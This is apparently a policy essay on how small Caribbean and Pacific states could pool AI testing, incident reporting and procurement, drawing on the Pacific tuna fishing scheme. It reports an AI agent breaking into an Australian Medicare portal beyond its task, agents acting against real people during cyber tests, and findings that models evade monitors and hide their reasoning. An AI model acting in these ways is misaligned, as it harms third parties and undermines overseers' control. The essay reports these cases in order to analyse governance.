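A regional body would need people to test models in Creoles or Pacific languages before it could trade the results. In *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*, Mohamed Shareef, a former minister of state in the Maldives, argues that a country of a few hundred thousand people cannot audit a frontier model by itself, and that small islands can find the people they need only by sharing them. He recommends shared technical bodies run through groups such as CARICOM and the Pacific Islands Forum. The Caribbean AI Task Force's *Final Report* (2026), published by the Caribbean Telecommunications Union, similarly proposes using existing regional institutions to bring regulators together and assess risks that no member can afford to assess alone. Neither proposal includes a budget, and the task force deliberately left costs to the institutions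 that would do the work.

### What the British institute costs

UK AISI is the obvious model for a testing body, but it is expensive. Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), allotted it £66 million for 2025–26 and plans £60 million a year until 2029–30, just to maintain current operations. According to DSIT's accounts for 2025–26, the institute has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers.

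The table compares this with public bodies in small states, using an exchange rate of US$1.33 to the pound. The figures for St Kitts and Nevis come from Caribbean National Weekly and from *Government Unveils EC $1.075 Billion Budget Allocation for 2026*, published by the St. Kitts and Nevis Consulate General in Toronto.

| Body | Year | US$ million |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 2026–27, planned | 80 |
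| Prime Minister's Office, St Kitts and Nevis | 2026 | 27 |
| Agriculture, St Kitts and Nevis | 2026 | 8 |
| ECTEL, serving five states | 2015 | 2.4 |

The British institute's budget is about a fifth of what the government of St Kitts and Nevis plans to spend in 2026. If CARICOM's fifteen members set up an institute with the same budget and split the cost equally, each would pay about US$5.3 million, or two-thirds of St Kitts and Nevis's budget for agriculture.

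But the British budget also pays for research programmes and for tests that a small region does not need to repeat. ECTEL's budget is a better guide to what small states will keep paying for, so the question is which tasks a unit could do well on two or three million dollars a year.

### Safety reports and a register

Reading what developers and evaluators publish is the task that needs the fewest resources. A couple of analysts could follow the main models and write short notes for ministries on which version the evaluators tested, what they looked for and who could edit their report. The analysts would need enough technical knowledge to notice what a report leaves out, but they would not need computing power or the developer's cooperation. However, they would see only the public evidence.

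The unit could also keep a register of the AI systems that governments use. For each one, the register would list the supplier, the underlying model, the decisions the system affects and the official responsible. It would cost little, because ministries already have most of this information from the contracts they signed. If something went wrong with a model, the unit could see at once which hospitals and tax offices depend on it.

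Shareef's proposed standards would require more from suppliers, including advance notice of model changes that affect who qualifies for a service, and lists of their training-data sources, their subcontractors and the countries involved. He says that open-source code already exists for two of his five requirements, so a regulator with three staff would not have to start from nothing. He also concedes that small states' contracts are too small to give regulators much leverage. A register that relied on suppliers' answers would therefore have gaps, but one could start immediately using only information from ministries.

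Even the simple version of the register would miss officials who paste documents into a public chatbot on their own phones. It would also go out of date unless ministries had a reason to update it. The unit could give them a reason by advising only on contracts in the register.

### Testing models in local languages

The strongest case for a regional unit is local-language testing. The task force found that models do worse on Caribbean English and Creoles but gives no error rates, so a health ministry cannot tell whether a clinic tool makes slightly more mistakes locally than abroad or several times as many.

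*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from five large technology companies on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in the United States. The systems made about 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. These figures do not carry over to the Caribbean today, because the systems are long out of date and African American English is not Caribbean English, but a shared unit could use the same method.

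A Caribbean unit could test a medical assistant in this way:

1. Speakers from several islands record 400 questions that patients really ask, once in everyday speech and once in standard English.
2. Nurses write down what a correct answer to each question must contain, before they see any model's answers.
3. Engineers put both versions of each question to every model.
4. Reviewers mark the answers without knowing which version or model produced them.
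5. The unit publishes the two error rates for each model and repeats the test after major updates.

A test's precision depends on the number of questions. If a model gets 8% of 400 questions wrong, its true error rate is probably between 5% and 11%. With 100 questions, the range would be about 3% to 13%, which is too wide to tell a good tool from a poor one. These ranges assume a fair sample of speakers. Four hundred recordings of the same ten people would be much less informative.

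UK AISI's testing platform, Inspect, is free and open source, and in June 2026 UK AISI released more of the code behind its evaluations. That month it also published a test, in five languages, of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. Finding speakers, recording them and paying experts to mark the answers is the expensive part, and most of these costs arise in the region.

A small organisation can do this. The task force cites New Zealand's Te Hiku Media, which used 30 years of archive recordings to develop Māori language technology. The task force concludes that communities should keep control of their recordings. Control also matters for a test, because a developer that obtained the questions could train a model to answer them, and the scores would be meaningless.

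Testing in some languages would be easy to share. Saint Lucia and Dominica have very similar French-based Creoles, and Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu have closely related English-based ones. But Papua New Guinea alone has more than 800 languages, so a Pacific unit would have to leave out nearly all of them.

A unit could also use the same recordings to test safety. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as how to make a weapon, and these safeguards may work less well in a language the developer hardly tested. The unit could check this on public models without special access.

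### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament:

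| Date, Australian time | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent breaks into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
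| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal had a security hole | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security office and Australia's AI safety institute learn of the breach | 92 |

The agent took public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

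Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, raised OpenAI's Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, about how long it had taken to disclose it. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response. In November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator and standards for every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, which he plans to put to parliament in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that companies would face significant penalties if they refused independent checks of their models or failed to report incidents quickly. The government is also considering a criminal offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model causing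 harm.

Until that law passes, companies can choose whether to tell Australia about such breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to the Australian parliament and said they would welcome a legal duty to report them, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

### What a smaller state could expect

A Caribbean government can expect at best the same treatment as Australia, a voluntary email some months late. Developers have little reason to withhold it, because sending an email takes almost no effort, and OpenAI wrote to Australia without any legal duty to do so. The larger difference is in the capacity to handle the email. Services Australia had staff who checked the inbox daily, a security centre open around the clock and specialists who could confirm the security hole. Data protection authorities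 in small island states have between one and five technical staff, according to Shareef. Some of their governments' data is also stored in foreign companies' clouds, so a developer might notify the cloud company and not the ministry.

A small state would also have much less influence over what happened next. Any prime minister can complain at the United Nations, but few could expect a frontier developer to accept new rules to stay in their market. Novelty also helped Australia, since this was the first known breach of its kind there. A tenth breach, on a smaller island, may get little attention.

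A shared unit could cheaply improve how member governments receive incident reports. It would give developers one address for all its members, check it every day, keep an up-to-date list of whom to call in each government, and help ministries confirm and fix vulnerabilities. Developers may prefer this to looking up fifteen security offices. But in the Australian case, only the last nine of the 92 days passed after OpenAI's email, so a shared inbox could have saved at most nine days. During the other 83 days, OpenAI either had not found the breach or had not reported it. An enforceable reporting deadline could shorten that kind of delay if the company had enough to lose by missing it.

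Most reports would probably be local, from a clinic whose software gave bad advice or a newspaper that received a fake video. Two days before Ireland's presidential election in 2025, videos imitating a news broadcast falsely claimed that a candidate, Catherine Connolly, had withdrawn. The task force warns that Caribbean newsrooms have few resources and do little fact-checking together. A regional unit could alert fourteen other governments when a fake appeared in one country, and record which kinds of failure recur. It would need a reporting channel that people know about before an election, and clear limits on its role so that governments could not use it to label criticism as fake.

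### Testing for dangerous abilities

A shared unit could not test whether an unreleased model would help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, which is the task Shareef's argument begins with. Testers need the developer's permission, specialists in those threats and a secure place to work. UK AISI has access agreements with the developers. It also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. No CARICOM member has a comparable set of agencies, and the fifteen governments would not gain one by pooling their resources.

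Such tests can also harm other people. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after AI agents acted against real people and organisations during its test of Claude Mythos 5. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tightening internet access, monitoring tests as they run and reconsidering how they are designed. Several AISI teams worked on this with the cyber security centre's help, and by October the institute could resume most of its testing. A unit with four engineers would have had to stop all its other work to do the same. If its test had hurt a company in another country, its member states would also have had to answer for the damage.

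Pooling would let small states do only some of what Shareef says they cannot do alone. A joint unit could audit how well a public model serves their citizens, but they would still have to rely on the larger institutes to test the model's most dangerous abilities.

### When models are harder to oversee

Those larger institutes are finding their own work more difficult. The usual way to supervise an AI agent is to have a second model review the agent's actions, the reasoning it writes as it works, or both, and block harmful steps. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* on tests that UK AISI had run on frontier models before release. They found that many of the properties that make this supervision possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

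The institute's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reports, for example, that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when told to. Recent models instructed to escape from weak simulated enclosures also evaded a monitor more often when it could see only their actions.

If the unit could not rely on a model's written reasoning, its local-language tests would suffer little, because a nurse can mark an answer about insulin as right or wrong without knowing how the model reached it. Investigations into why a system had failed would suffer more, because reading that reasoning is about the easiest method a small team has.

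Developers would also report fewer incidents if they found it harder to recognise misbehaviour. Australia learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI went back through its records and recognised what the agent had done. Without such reports, a regional register could stay empty while incidents became more common. Testing for dangerous abilities would also become riskier, since UK AISI now depends on monitoring to keep its own tests under control.

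A small unit could still help ministries depend less on monitoring. It could advise them to give an AI agent access only to the files it needs, to keep logs where the agent cannot alter them, and to require an official's approval before the agent sends money or deletes records. These precautions limit the damage an agent can do even when nobody can tell what it is planning.

### A unit of 15 people

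Suppose CARICOM's members set up a unit with 15 staff inside an existing regional body. Every figure in this budget is an assumption, in thousands of US dollars a year:

| Item | Staff | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Director and four test engineers, at 150 each | 5 | 750 |
| Language and data staff, at 70 each | 3 | 210 |
| Analysts who read safety reports | 2 | 140 |
| Advisers on the register and contracts | 2 | 140 |
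| Incident officers | 2 | 140 |
| Lawyer | 1 | 70 |
| Recordings, speakers and expert markers | | 250 |
| Model fees and computing | | 150 |
| Travel, training and security | | 200 |
| Office and accounts, paid to the host body | | 250 |
| Total | 15 | 2,300 |

The unit would cost about as much as ECTEL did in 2015. If fifteen members split the cost equally, each would pay US$153,000, roughly the cost of one test engineer and less than 2% of St Kitts and Nevis's agriculture budget. If only five states joined, each would pay US$460,000. If the engineers and director cost twice as much, which is quite possible given competition from other employers, each of fifteen members would pay US$203,000.

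Matching UK AISI's spending per person would be far more expensive. Its 2025–26 budget is up to £660,000 per member of technical staff, though this also covers grants, computing and other employees. At that rate, a team of 15 would cost about US$13 million. The smaller budget is realistic only because the unit would leave dangerous tests to others.

The engineers' time limits what the unit can cover. Assume the four engineers each work 220 days a year, or 880 days in total. Building a new set of test questions takes 60 days, and running an existing set on one model takes 10. Building six new sets a year uses 360 days, and running all six on four models twice a year uses another 480. That leaves 40 days, enough to check two products that ministries are about to buy, at 20 days each.

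Two product checks a year for fifteen governments is very few. Running the tests once a year instead of twice would free 240 days, enough for 12 more checks, but the published results would go out of date as developers updated their models. Ministries would probably value the checks more, since they could act immediately on a warning about a contract they are about to sign. Outsiders, including the large AI institutes, would benefit more from the published results.

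The incident desk's two officers, working 40 hours each, would cover fewer than half of the 168 hours in a week, even when neither is ill or on holiday. With help from colleagues at weekends they could check the inbox every day, but round-the-clock cover would take at least five people. The unit also could not compel anyone to cooperate or inspect a developer's records, and it could test at most a few of the products used in members' schools, hospitals and police stations.

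Finding a host body for the unit may be easier than funding it. Konris Maynard, the minister who chairs ECTEL's council, said in February 2026 that the regulator was well placed to protect consumers amid rapid advances in AI, according to Nevis Pages' *Council of Ministers Reaffirms ECTEL's Role in Safeguarding Consumers Amid Emerging Technologies* (2026). But ECTEL serves only five states, and its spectrum fees fund other work.

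### Keeping the staff

A test engineer in Port of Spain with two years' experience evaluating frontier models could probably find a better-paid job in London or San Francisco. Skilled emigration from the Caribbean is an old problem, but current figures are scarce. The usually cited estimates come from International Monetary Fund research published in 2006, and the task force warns that rates may have changed a lot since then.

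Pooling staff reduces the damage when people leave. Suppose an engineer stays two years on average and takes six months to replace, so each post is empty a fifth of the time. A country with one post would have no engineer for over two months of an average year. If engineers left independently of one another, a shared unit with four posts would be fully staffed only 41% of the time, but it would be without any engineers less than 0.2% of the time. Departures may not be independent, since a developer that recruits one member of a team often wants the rest.

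Waiting times at the medicines unit doubled after it lost its only full-time officer, so small teams need written test procedures and at least two people who can run each test. Higher pay would help retain staff, but a regional body that pays its engineers more than a permanent secretary earns will face objections from its members' finance ministers.

The unit could also hire people who have left the region, since much of the work can be done remotely. A Jamaican engineer in Toronto who understands Patois is more useful for testing speech recognition than a better-known specialist who does not. Secondments from larger institutes could fill gaps. UK AISI has an agreement with Australia's institute to collaborate on evaluation practice and share research findings, and a regional unit could propose a similar one that includes a few months of an evaluator's time.

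If the unit recruits within the region and hires the one person in each ministry who understands AI, members will receive better advice but have nobody left who can act on it. Returning staff to their governments after a year or two would avoid this, though the unit would lose experienced people more often. The incident officers and contract advisers could rotate, since they need contacts in the ministries as much as technical skill. The engineers should stay as long as the unit can keep them.

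## Setting joint conditions for foreign companies

A condition on a foreign company works only if the company would rather meet it than leave. The best precedent for small states comes from tuna fishing. The eight Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA), a treaty they signed in 1982, set joint terms for fleets that belong mostly to companies from larger countries, and those fleets now pay them about half a billion US dollars a year. The parties are the Federated States of Micronesia, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Tuvalu. Tokelau, a New Zealand territory, also takes part.

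### The vessel day scheme

Under the law of the sea, a coastal state controls fishing up to 200 nautical miles from its shores. Before the scheme, fleets bought access through separate agreements that set few limits on how much they fished. The members capped the number of boats in 1992, replaced that cap with a limit on fishing days in 2007, agreed on a minimum price in 2010 and put the whole scheme into practice by 2012. The scheme covers purse seiners, ships that surround a school of tuna with a net.

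PNA's *Palau Arrangement for the Management of the Western Pacific Fishery as Amended* (2025) contains the current rules, which work like this:

1. Members meet each year and set the total number of fishing days for the next year. The cap has been 44,033 days since 2017.
2. They divide the days among themselves using a formula that they keep confidential.
3. Each member sells its days to fleets at or above the minimum price, now US$8,000. Members can transfer days to one another or pool them, but unused days expire at the end of the year.
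4. Every boat must be on a shared register and transmit its position at least once an hour. A boat that cannot report its position must stow its nets and go to port.
5. The PNA office counts the days. A boat longer than 80 metres uses up one and a half days for each day it fishes, and one shorter than 50 metres uses half a day.
6. A member that oversells by 100 days or more loses 120% of the excess from its next year's allocation.

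Members' income from licences has risen steeply:

| Year | Members' revenue, US$ million |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 60 |
| 2012 | 229 |
| 2015 | 357 |
| 2024 | 502 |

The figures for 2010 and 2012 come from Samoa News' *PNA'S fisheries management triples revenue to its Pacific members*, and the 2015 figure comes from Devpolicy Blog (2016), which gives US$64 million for 2010. The 2024 figure comes from the Republic of Kiribati's *Fishing License Revenues in Kiribati* (2026), which gives US$160 million for 2010. The lower 2010 figure is more plausible because an independent review that the PNA office commissioned in 2014 found that fees had risen almost fivefold since 2010, and five times US$160 million would be more than members earn now.

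Tuna prices also rose in those years, so the scheme does not explain the whole increase. The catch in members' waters was worth US$1.9 billion in 2010 and just over US$3 billion in 2012. If members had kept their 2010 share of about 3%, they would have earned roughly US$95 million in 2012 instead of the US$229 million they did earn. Most of the early gain therefore came from taking a larger share of the catch's value.

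Selling fishing days also steadies income, because fleets pay for the right to fish rather than for their catch. In 2024 the tuna catch in Kiribati's waters fell by 56%, but the country's licence income fell by only 2%, to 210 million Australian dollars. Steady income matters a lot to Kiribati, whose government has usually drawn more than 70% of its revenue from fishing since 2014.

The 2014 review gave more credit to the price of fishing days than to the cap on them. If a scheme limits only the number of days, owners respond by building boats that catch more per day. A high fee removes much of the profit from doing so. The reviewers estimated that members could probably charge between US$12,000 and US$17,000 a day. The minimum was then US$6,000, and the members raised it to US$8,000 in January 2015 (RNZ, *PNA fishing access costs rise*, 2015).

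### Attempts to undercut it

Fleets and their governments looked for cheaper days, and some members sold them. Yeeting, Weikard and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising cooperation through pragmatic tolerance*, collected the prices for 2014:

| Arrangement | Price per day, US$ |
|---|---|
| Standard minimum price | 6,000 |
| American boats under a separate treaty | 5,500 |
| Boats in joint ventures with members | 4,000 |
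| European boats in Kiribati | 2,207 |

Kiribati gave European boats their discount in return for US$8 million in aid from the European Union. Members also disagreed about which days to count. In 2014 they classed 7,660 days as "non-fishing days", about 15% of all the days boats spent in their waters. Yeeting and colleagues think boats were fishing on most of those days, and the PNA office itself called this a prominent loophole.

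Yeeting and colleagues argue that tolerating such breaches kept the group together. They estimate that Papua New Guinea earned US$144 million in 2014, including joint-venture dividends, jobs and grants, but would have earned US$93 million if everyone had followed the rules. Strict enforcement might have driven out the member with the largest share of days. However, they find that the group as a whole would gain from full compliance over the long term, because overfishing reduces later catches.

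A weakness of the model is that it assumes a member who left could still sell its days at the group's minimum price. On that basis, it estimates Kiribati's income at US$95 million outside the group and US$66 million inside. But if Kiribati, with a quarter of the days, had begun selling freely, the price would probably have fallen for everyone, including Kiribati. This may be why it stayed, and why it gave in when the others objected to its deal with Europe.

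Kiribati applied the vessel day scheme to Spanish boats in 2015. The EU refused the terms, the agreement lapsed and the boats left for the Cook Islands. In 2017 distant fishing nations pushed for rights that would belong to the countries whose flags the boats fly, and the PNA members refused (Radio New Zealand, *PNA countries oppose 'flag state' push*, 2017). The EU finally accepted the scheme in 2023. American boats still have their own treaty, but it pays much better than it used to. Its Pacific island parties, a larger group than the PNA, received US$50.4 million in August 2026, the second payout of the year (Ganivatu, *Pacific Island parties receive $50.4 million under US Tuna Treaty*, 2026).

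Kiribati therefore went about eight years without an agreement with the EU. It could afford to because other fleets wanted to buy its fishing days. In 2020–2024, China, South Korea and Taiwan supplied about two-thirds of its licence income, while Spain and the EU supplied very little.

### Why the fleets stayed

The members' waters supply around half of the world's skipjack, the tuna in most cans. According to the Forum Fisheries Agency's *How Pacific Island nations built one of the world's largest sustainable tuna* (2024), boats in this part of the Pacific catch most of their tuna inside coastal states' waters, whereas boats in nearly all other oceans catch most of theirs on the high seas, where no country can charge them. A fleet that refuses to pay can fish elsewhere, but it will struggle to catch as much.

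International law gives the members undisputed rights over the fish, and satellites make it easy to see who is fishing. The members also had a strong reason to hold out, because fishing brings in 70–80% of government revenue in some of them. The AI equivalent would be something that developers need, cannot easily find elsewhere and can get only with governments' permission.

### What AI companies need from small states

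Small states' most obvious leverage over foreign companies is their customers, but an island's customers matter little to a company the size of Anthropic. Its revenue was US$17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). The eight members of the Eastern Caribbean Currency Union together produce roughly US$10 billion in a whole year, and the Caribbean Telecommunications Union's figures on food imports imply that all of CARICOM produced about US$92 billion a year in 2018–2020. Revenue and national output measure different things, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the difference in scale.

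Suppose, for illustration, that one resident in 20 pays US$20 a month for an AI assistant, and three developers share the market equally. Saint Lucia, with about 180,000 people, would bring each developer US$720,000 a year. The English-speaking and Dutch-speaking Caribbean, with 7.1 million people, would bring each one about US$28 million. If a condition cost each developer US$1 million a year to meet, a developer would lose money by staying in Saint Lucia alone but would have good reason to stay in the region, as long as the same work satisfied every member.

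Pooling therefore helps more against a company that compares costs with local sales than against one that worries about precedent. US$28 million is about 0.04% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, and a developer might give up that amount to discourage larger countries from copying the condition.

Public contracts would be worth less than the whole consumer market, but governments control them completely. A ministry can refuse a supplier without a new law and without cutting off anyone else's access.

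Personal data gives small states limited bargaining power. Developers train models mostly on text they can collect anywhere, and data from a few million more customers adds little. Recordings in Creole or Pacific languages and well-organised health records are scarcer. Governments and communities could charge for them or attach terms, but a developer can do without them and accept that its product works badly on the islands.

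Cable landings give a few islands some influence because Google, a frontier AI developer, also builds undersea cables. It has chosen Fiji as a stop on a new route between the United States and Australia. However, international law lets companies lay cables through a country's 200-mile zone without buying access, so a government controls only whether the cable comes ashore. An island that refuses a landing mostly hurts its own internet users.

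Anguilla has the .ai internet domain, which it received decades ago because of the territory's name. Selling .ai addresses earned its government about US$39 million in 2024, almost a quarter of its revenue. The domain is the closest thing in the Caribbean to a fishing zone, but companies would probably move to other addresses if Anguilla tied it to safety rules.

Small states also have votes in international organisations, but these votes matter to a developer only if the organisation's decisions affect its business. Votes are easier to trade with governments than with companies.

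### The case for regulating deployers

Countries can also regulate AI where organisations use it. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, call countries where businesses adapt and use other people's models "deployer states". They argue that even small ones can enforce rules on AI, for several reasons:

- A deployer, such as a hospital or an insurer, has staff and property in the country, so a regulator can fine it without help from abroad.
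- Many firms build products on top of the big models, so no single company dominates, and firms that obey the rules want the government to enforce them against competitors.
- Deployers would like developers to carry more of the responsibility, so they may support rules that reach further up the chain.
- Supervising a deployer takes less rare expertise than supervising a developer.

The argument is sound for banks, where the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank could already tell licensees what to demand from AI suppliers. It is weaker for the rest of a small economy. Hacker and colleagues say it depends on competition among deployers, but many island industries have only two or three firms, one of which may be the government. Firms in that position can easily agree to resist a rule, and a regulator may hesitate to fine the only company that provides a service.

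Many people also use chatbots directly, with no local firm in between. If a teenager in Tonga asks a model for medical advice, there is no deployer in Tonga to regulate.

Hacker and colleagues accept that regulating deployers cannot deal with every risk. For example, a hospital can check how a model answers patients but cannot find out whether the developer secured it against theft. They think only a few powerful jurisdictions can enforce their laws against foreign developers, so the others should form coalitions, mainly to shape international technical standards. They also mention that coalitions could gain negotiating power by building up enough demand as buyers. Their main example of cooperation is the EU, but its market is so much larger that it is a discouraging model for islands.

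### How companies have responded to regulation

A company can leave a small market at little cost, and several have withheld services even from large ones. These cases include AI developers and other technology companies:

| When | Where | What the government did | How the company responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Italy | Ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data | OpenAI blocked ChatGPT, then returned after four weeks with privacy notices and an opt-out form |
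| Mid-2023 | EU | Ireland's regulator questioned Google about its chatbot, Bard | Google launched there two months late, with more privacy controls |
| August 2023 | Canada | Passed a law making platforms pay for news | Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram; Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year |
| July 2024 | Brazil | Ordered Meta to stop training AI on users' posts | Meta suspended AI features until it agreed to notify users and let them object |
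| July 2024 | EU | Left companies unsure how its data rules applied to AI | Meta withheld models that could interpret images |
| January 2025 | Italy | Questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek about data | DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it, and Italy ordered a block |
| February 2025 | United Kingdom | Reportedly demanded access to encrypted backups | Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British users |
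| August 2025 | Mississippi | Required age checks on social media | Bluesky, a small social network, blocked the whole state |
| January 2026 | Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked the chatbot Grok over sexualised images of real people | Its owner restricted the images, and both countries lifted their blocks within weeks |

Companies mostly complied when the change took little work, such as a notice or an opt-out form that a few engineers can build in a few weeks. They were more likely to refuse when the demand threatened their business model or applied to something they sell worldwide, as with news payments and encryption.

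The table includes no small states, so it cannot show how often companies leave them. Italy has 59 million people, Indonesia has more than 280 million, and Mississippi, the smallest place listed, has about three million. The company that left Mississippi had only a few dozen employees. But if developers will hold back products from the EU for months, a Caribbean island that acted alone in imposing an expensive condition could expect to lose the service.

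DeepSeek's response may be more typical of what a small state would face. The company did not negotiate, and Italy could only try to keep the app out. Latin America and the Caribbean receive 1.12% of the world's AI investment but produce 6.6% of world output, according to the Caribbean Telecommunications Union. Developers therefore have very little property in the region that a court could seize.

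### Whether rules in large markets protect small ones

If a company finds it cheaper to sell one version everywhere, an EU rule can also protect people in Barbados. This is most likely for rules on how a developer builds and tests a model, because training a separate model for each country would be expensive. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes commitments to assess and reduce severe risks. If Anthropic finds a dangerous flaw while assessing these risks and corrects the model, Barbadians get the corrected model too. Anyone can also read the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires developers to publish.

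Rules about how a company treats its users spread to other countries much less, because the company can identify a user's country and apply an opt-out or a filter only there. Meta gave Europeans a form to object to AI training on their posts but did not offer most other users the same right. When X restricted sexualised images of real people in 2026, it blocked some of these images only where they were illegal.

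Small states can therefore set a useful joint condition by asking for protections that the company already provides elsewhere. Extending Europe's objection form to CARICOM would require translation into few languages and almost no new engineering, so leaving would cost the company more than complying. Fifteen identical laws against sexualised deepfakes would likewise give X a legal reason to switch on a filter it has already built.

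This differs from the "copy-paste governance" that the Caribbean task force warns against, because officials can check the result from their own phones, for example by testing whether an opt-out form works in Grenada. A copied duty to assess "systemic risk" would need specialist staff to enforce. The task force wants the region to decide the terms on which foreign models and platforms enter, and it would do best to start with terms that anyone can verify.

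### Buying AI together

Joint procurement is the most usable tool, because a government can set conditions as a customer that it could not enforce as a regulator. It can withhold payment without proving that the supplier broke a law, and if no supplier accepts its terms, citizens can still access AI services themselves. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on services also largely exempt government purchases, so a purchasing condition carries less legal risk than a market restriction.

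Eastern Caribbean governments have already bought medicines together for 40 years, with large savings. AI might bring smaller savings, since software prices depend less on shipping and order size. The main benefit would be that one legal team could negotiate terms for everyone. A joint contract could require the supplier to:

- name the model and version it uses, and give 60 days' notice before changing either
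- pass a test in the local languages before the first payment, with a partial refund if later results get worse
- report security breaches and serious errors to one regional address within 72 hours of finding them
- keep government data out of the training of its models, and delete it when the contract ends
- store logs of what an AI agent does where officials can read them and the agent cannot change them
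- continue the service for a year if the developer withdraws the model or leaves the market
- accept a court or arbitrator in the region and pay fixed sums for specified failures
- offer every member the same price and terms, including any discount it later gives one of them

Governments should expect to win notice periods and data terms more easily than unlimited liability. Large cloud companies often refuse changes to their standard contracts. A software firm that builds on someone else's model cannot guarantee what that model's developer will do, but it could promise to switch to another model within a set time.

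Joint purchasing could divide the work as the tuna scheme does. Members would agree on minimum terms and keep a joint register of suppliers that accept them, while each ministry chose its own products. If a supplier concealed a breach from Dominica, members could remove that supplier from the register, and it would lose sales in every member state. The tuna group lets any member veto the removal of a boat from its register. An AI register would work better if a majority could remove a supplier, because otherwise a single friendly government could keep a company on it.

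Joint buying could also help pay for testing. If members bought 40,000 AI licences for public servants at US$20 a month each, they would spend US$9.6 million a year. An 11% surcharge, the rate the medicines service charges, would raise about US$1.06 million, almost half the US$2.3 million a year budgeted above for the 15-person testing unit.

The obvious danger is that a developer could undercut the joint terms by offering one government free licences or training in return for a separate contract, much as Europe offered Kiribati aid in return for cheap fishing days. The last term on the list makes this less attractive, because the supplier would owe every other member the same discount. Members should also be prepared to tolerate a few exceptions at first, as the tuna group did. A lot of AI arrives as an update to office software that ministries already use, so the terms would also have to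 apply when those contracts come up for renewal.

Most frontier AI use would remain outside any government contract. Public procurement can protect a patient in a public clinic, but it doesn't directly protect someone who uses a chatbot at home. That person may benefit a little if suppliers find it easier to offer the same protections to private customers in the region.

### Retaliation

Even a condition that a company could afford to meet may provoke its home government. Since 2025 the United States has treated other countries' digital taxes and rules as trade barriers. In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign levies, fines and regulations that target American companies. That June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In August he threatened tariffs and limits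 on chip exports against countries that kept such taxes or rules.

In an agreement that October, Malaysia promised not to make American social media and cloud companies pay into a domestic fund. St Vincent's telecommunications commission wants large platforms to pay into a regional fund, which would be a similar target.

The EU has kept its digital laws and continued to fine American companies, although Washington has threatened to restrict European service firms in return. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the new tariffs did not authorise them, but the president can still use other trade laws. Small states are much less able to resist US pressure than Europe is. Many Caribbean goods enter the United States under duty-free preferences that the president can withdraw, and many families depend on visas and on money from relatives there.

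Acting together does not remove this exposure, since fifteen small economies are as easy to threaten as one. The American tuna boats accepted higher prices because they wanted the fish and because members could have sold the fishing days to someone else. States that set conditions on AI companies have no such alternative buyer.

Small states can still make retaliation less likely by applying the same terms to Chinese, European and American suppliers, avoiding special taxes, and using requirements that American states already impose. It would be awkward for Washington to call an incident-reporting duty an attack on American companies if California has a similar one, although the federal government has also objected to some state AI laws. Purchasing terms are the least provocative choice, because American agencies also set conditions on the software they buy.

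A small state that suffers unlawful retaliation could complain to the WTO, but Antigua and Barbuda's experience suggests that winning may not help. The country built an online gambling industry in the 1990s, but American laws stopped it from serving American customers, so in 2003 it brought a case against the United States. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that the United States had promised to open its market to foreign gambling services. It accepted that a country may restrict gambling to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown it applied its restrictions equally to American companies taking remote bets on horse races.

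The United States did not change its laws to comply. In 2007 it announced that it would withdraw gambling from its trade commitments, and WTO arbitrators let Antigua retaliate by up to US$21 million a year, far less than the US$3.4 billion it had requested. Raising tariffs on American goods would mostly have made imports more expensive for Antiguans, so the arbitrators let Antigua suspend American companies' intellectual property rights. Antigua could, for example, have sold American films without paying for them.

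Antigua received final authorisation in January 2013 but has not used it. American officials warned that using it would amount to government-authorised piracy and would discourage foreign investment. At US$21 million a year, the unpaid award has grown to about US$400 million since 2007. A government that loses a case today can also leave it unresolved by appealing, because the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019.

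## Negotiating as a bloc

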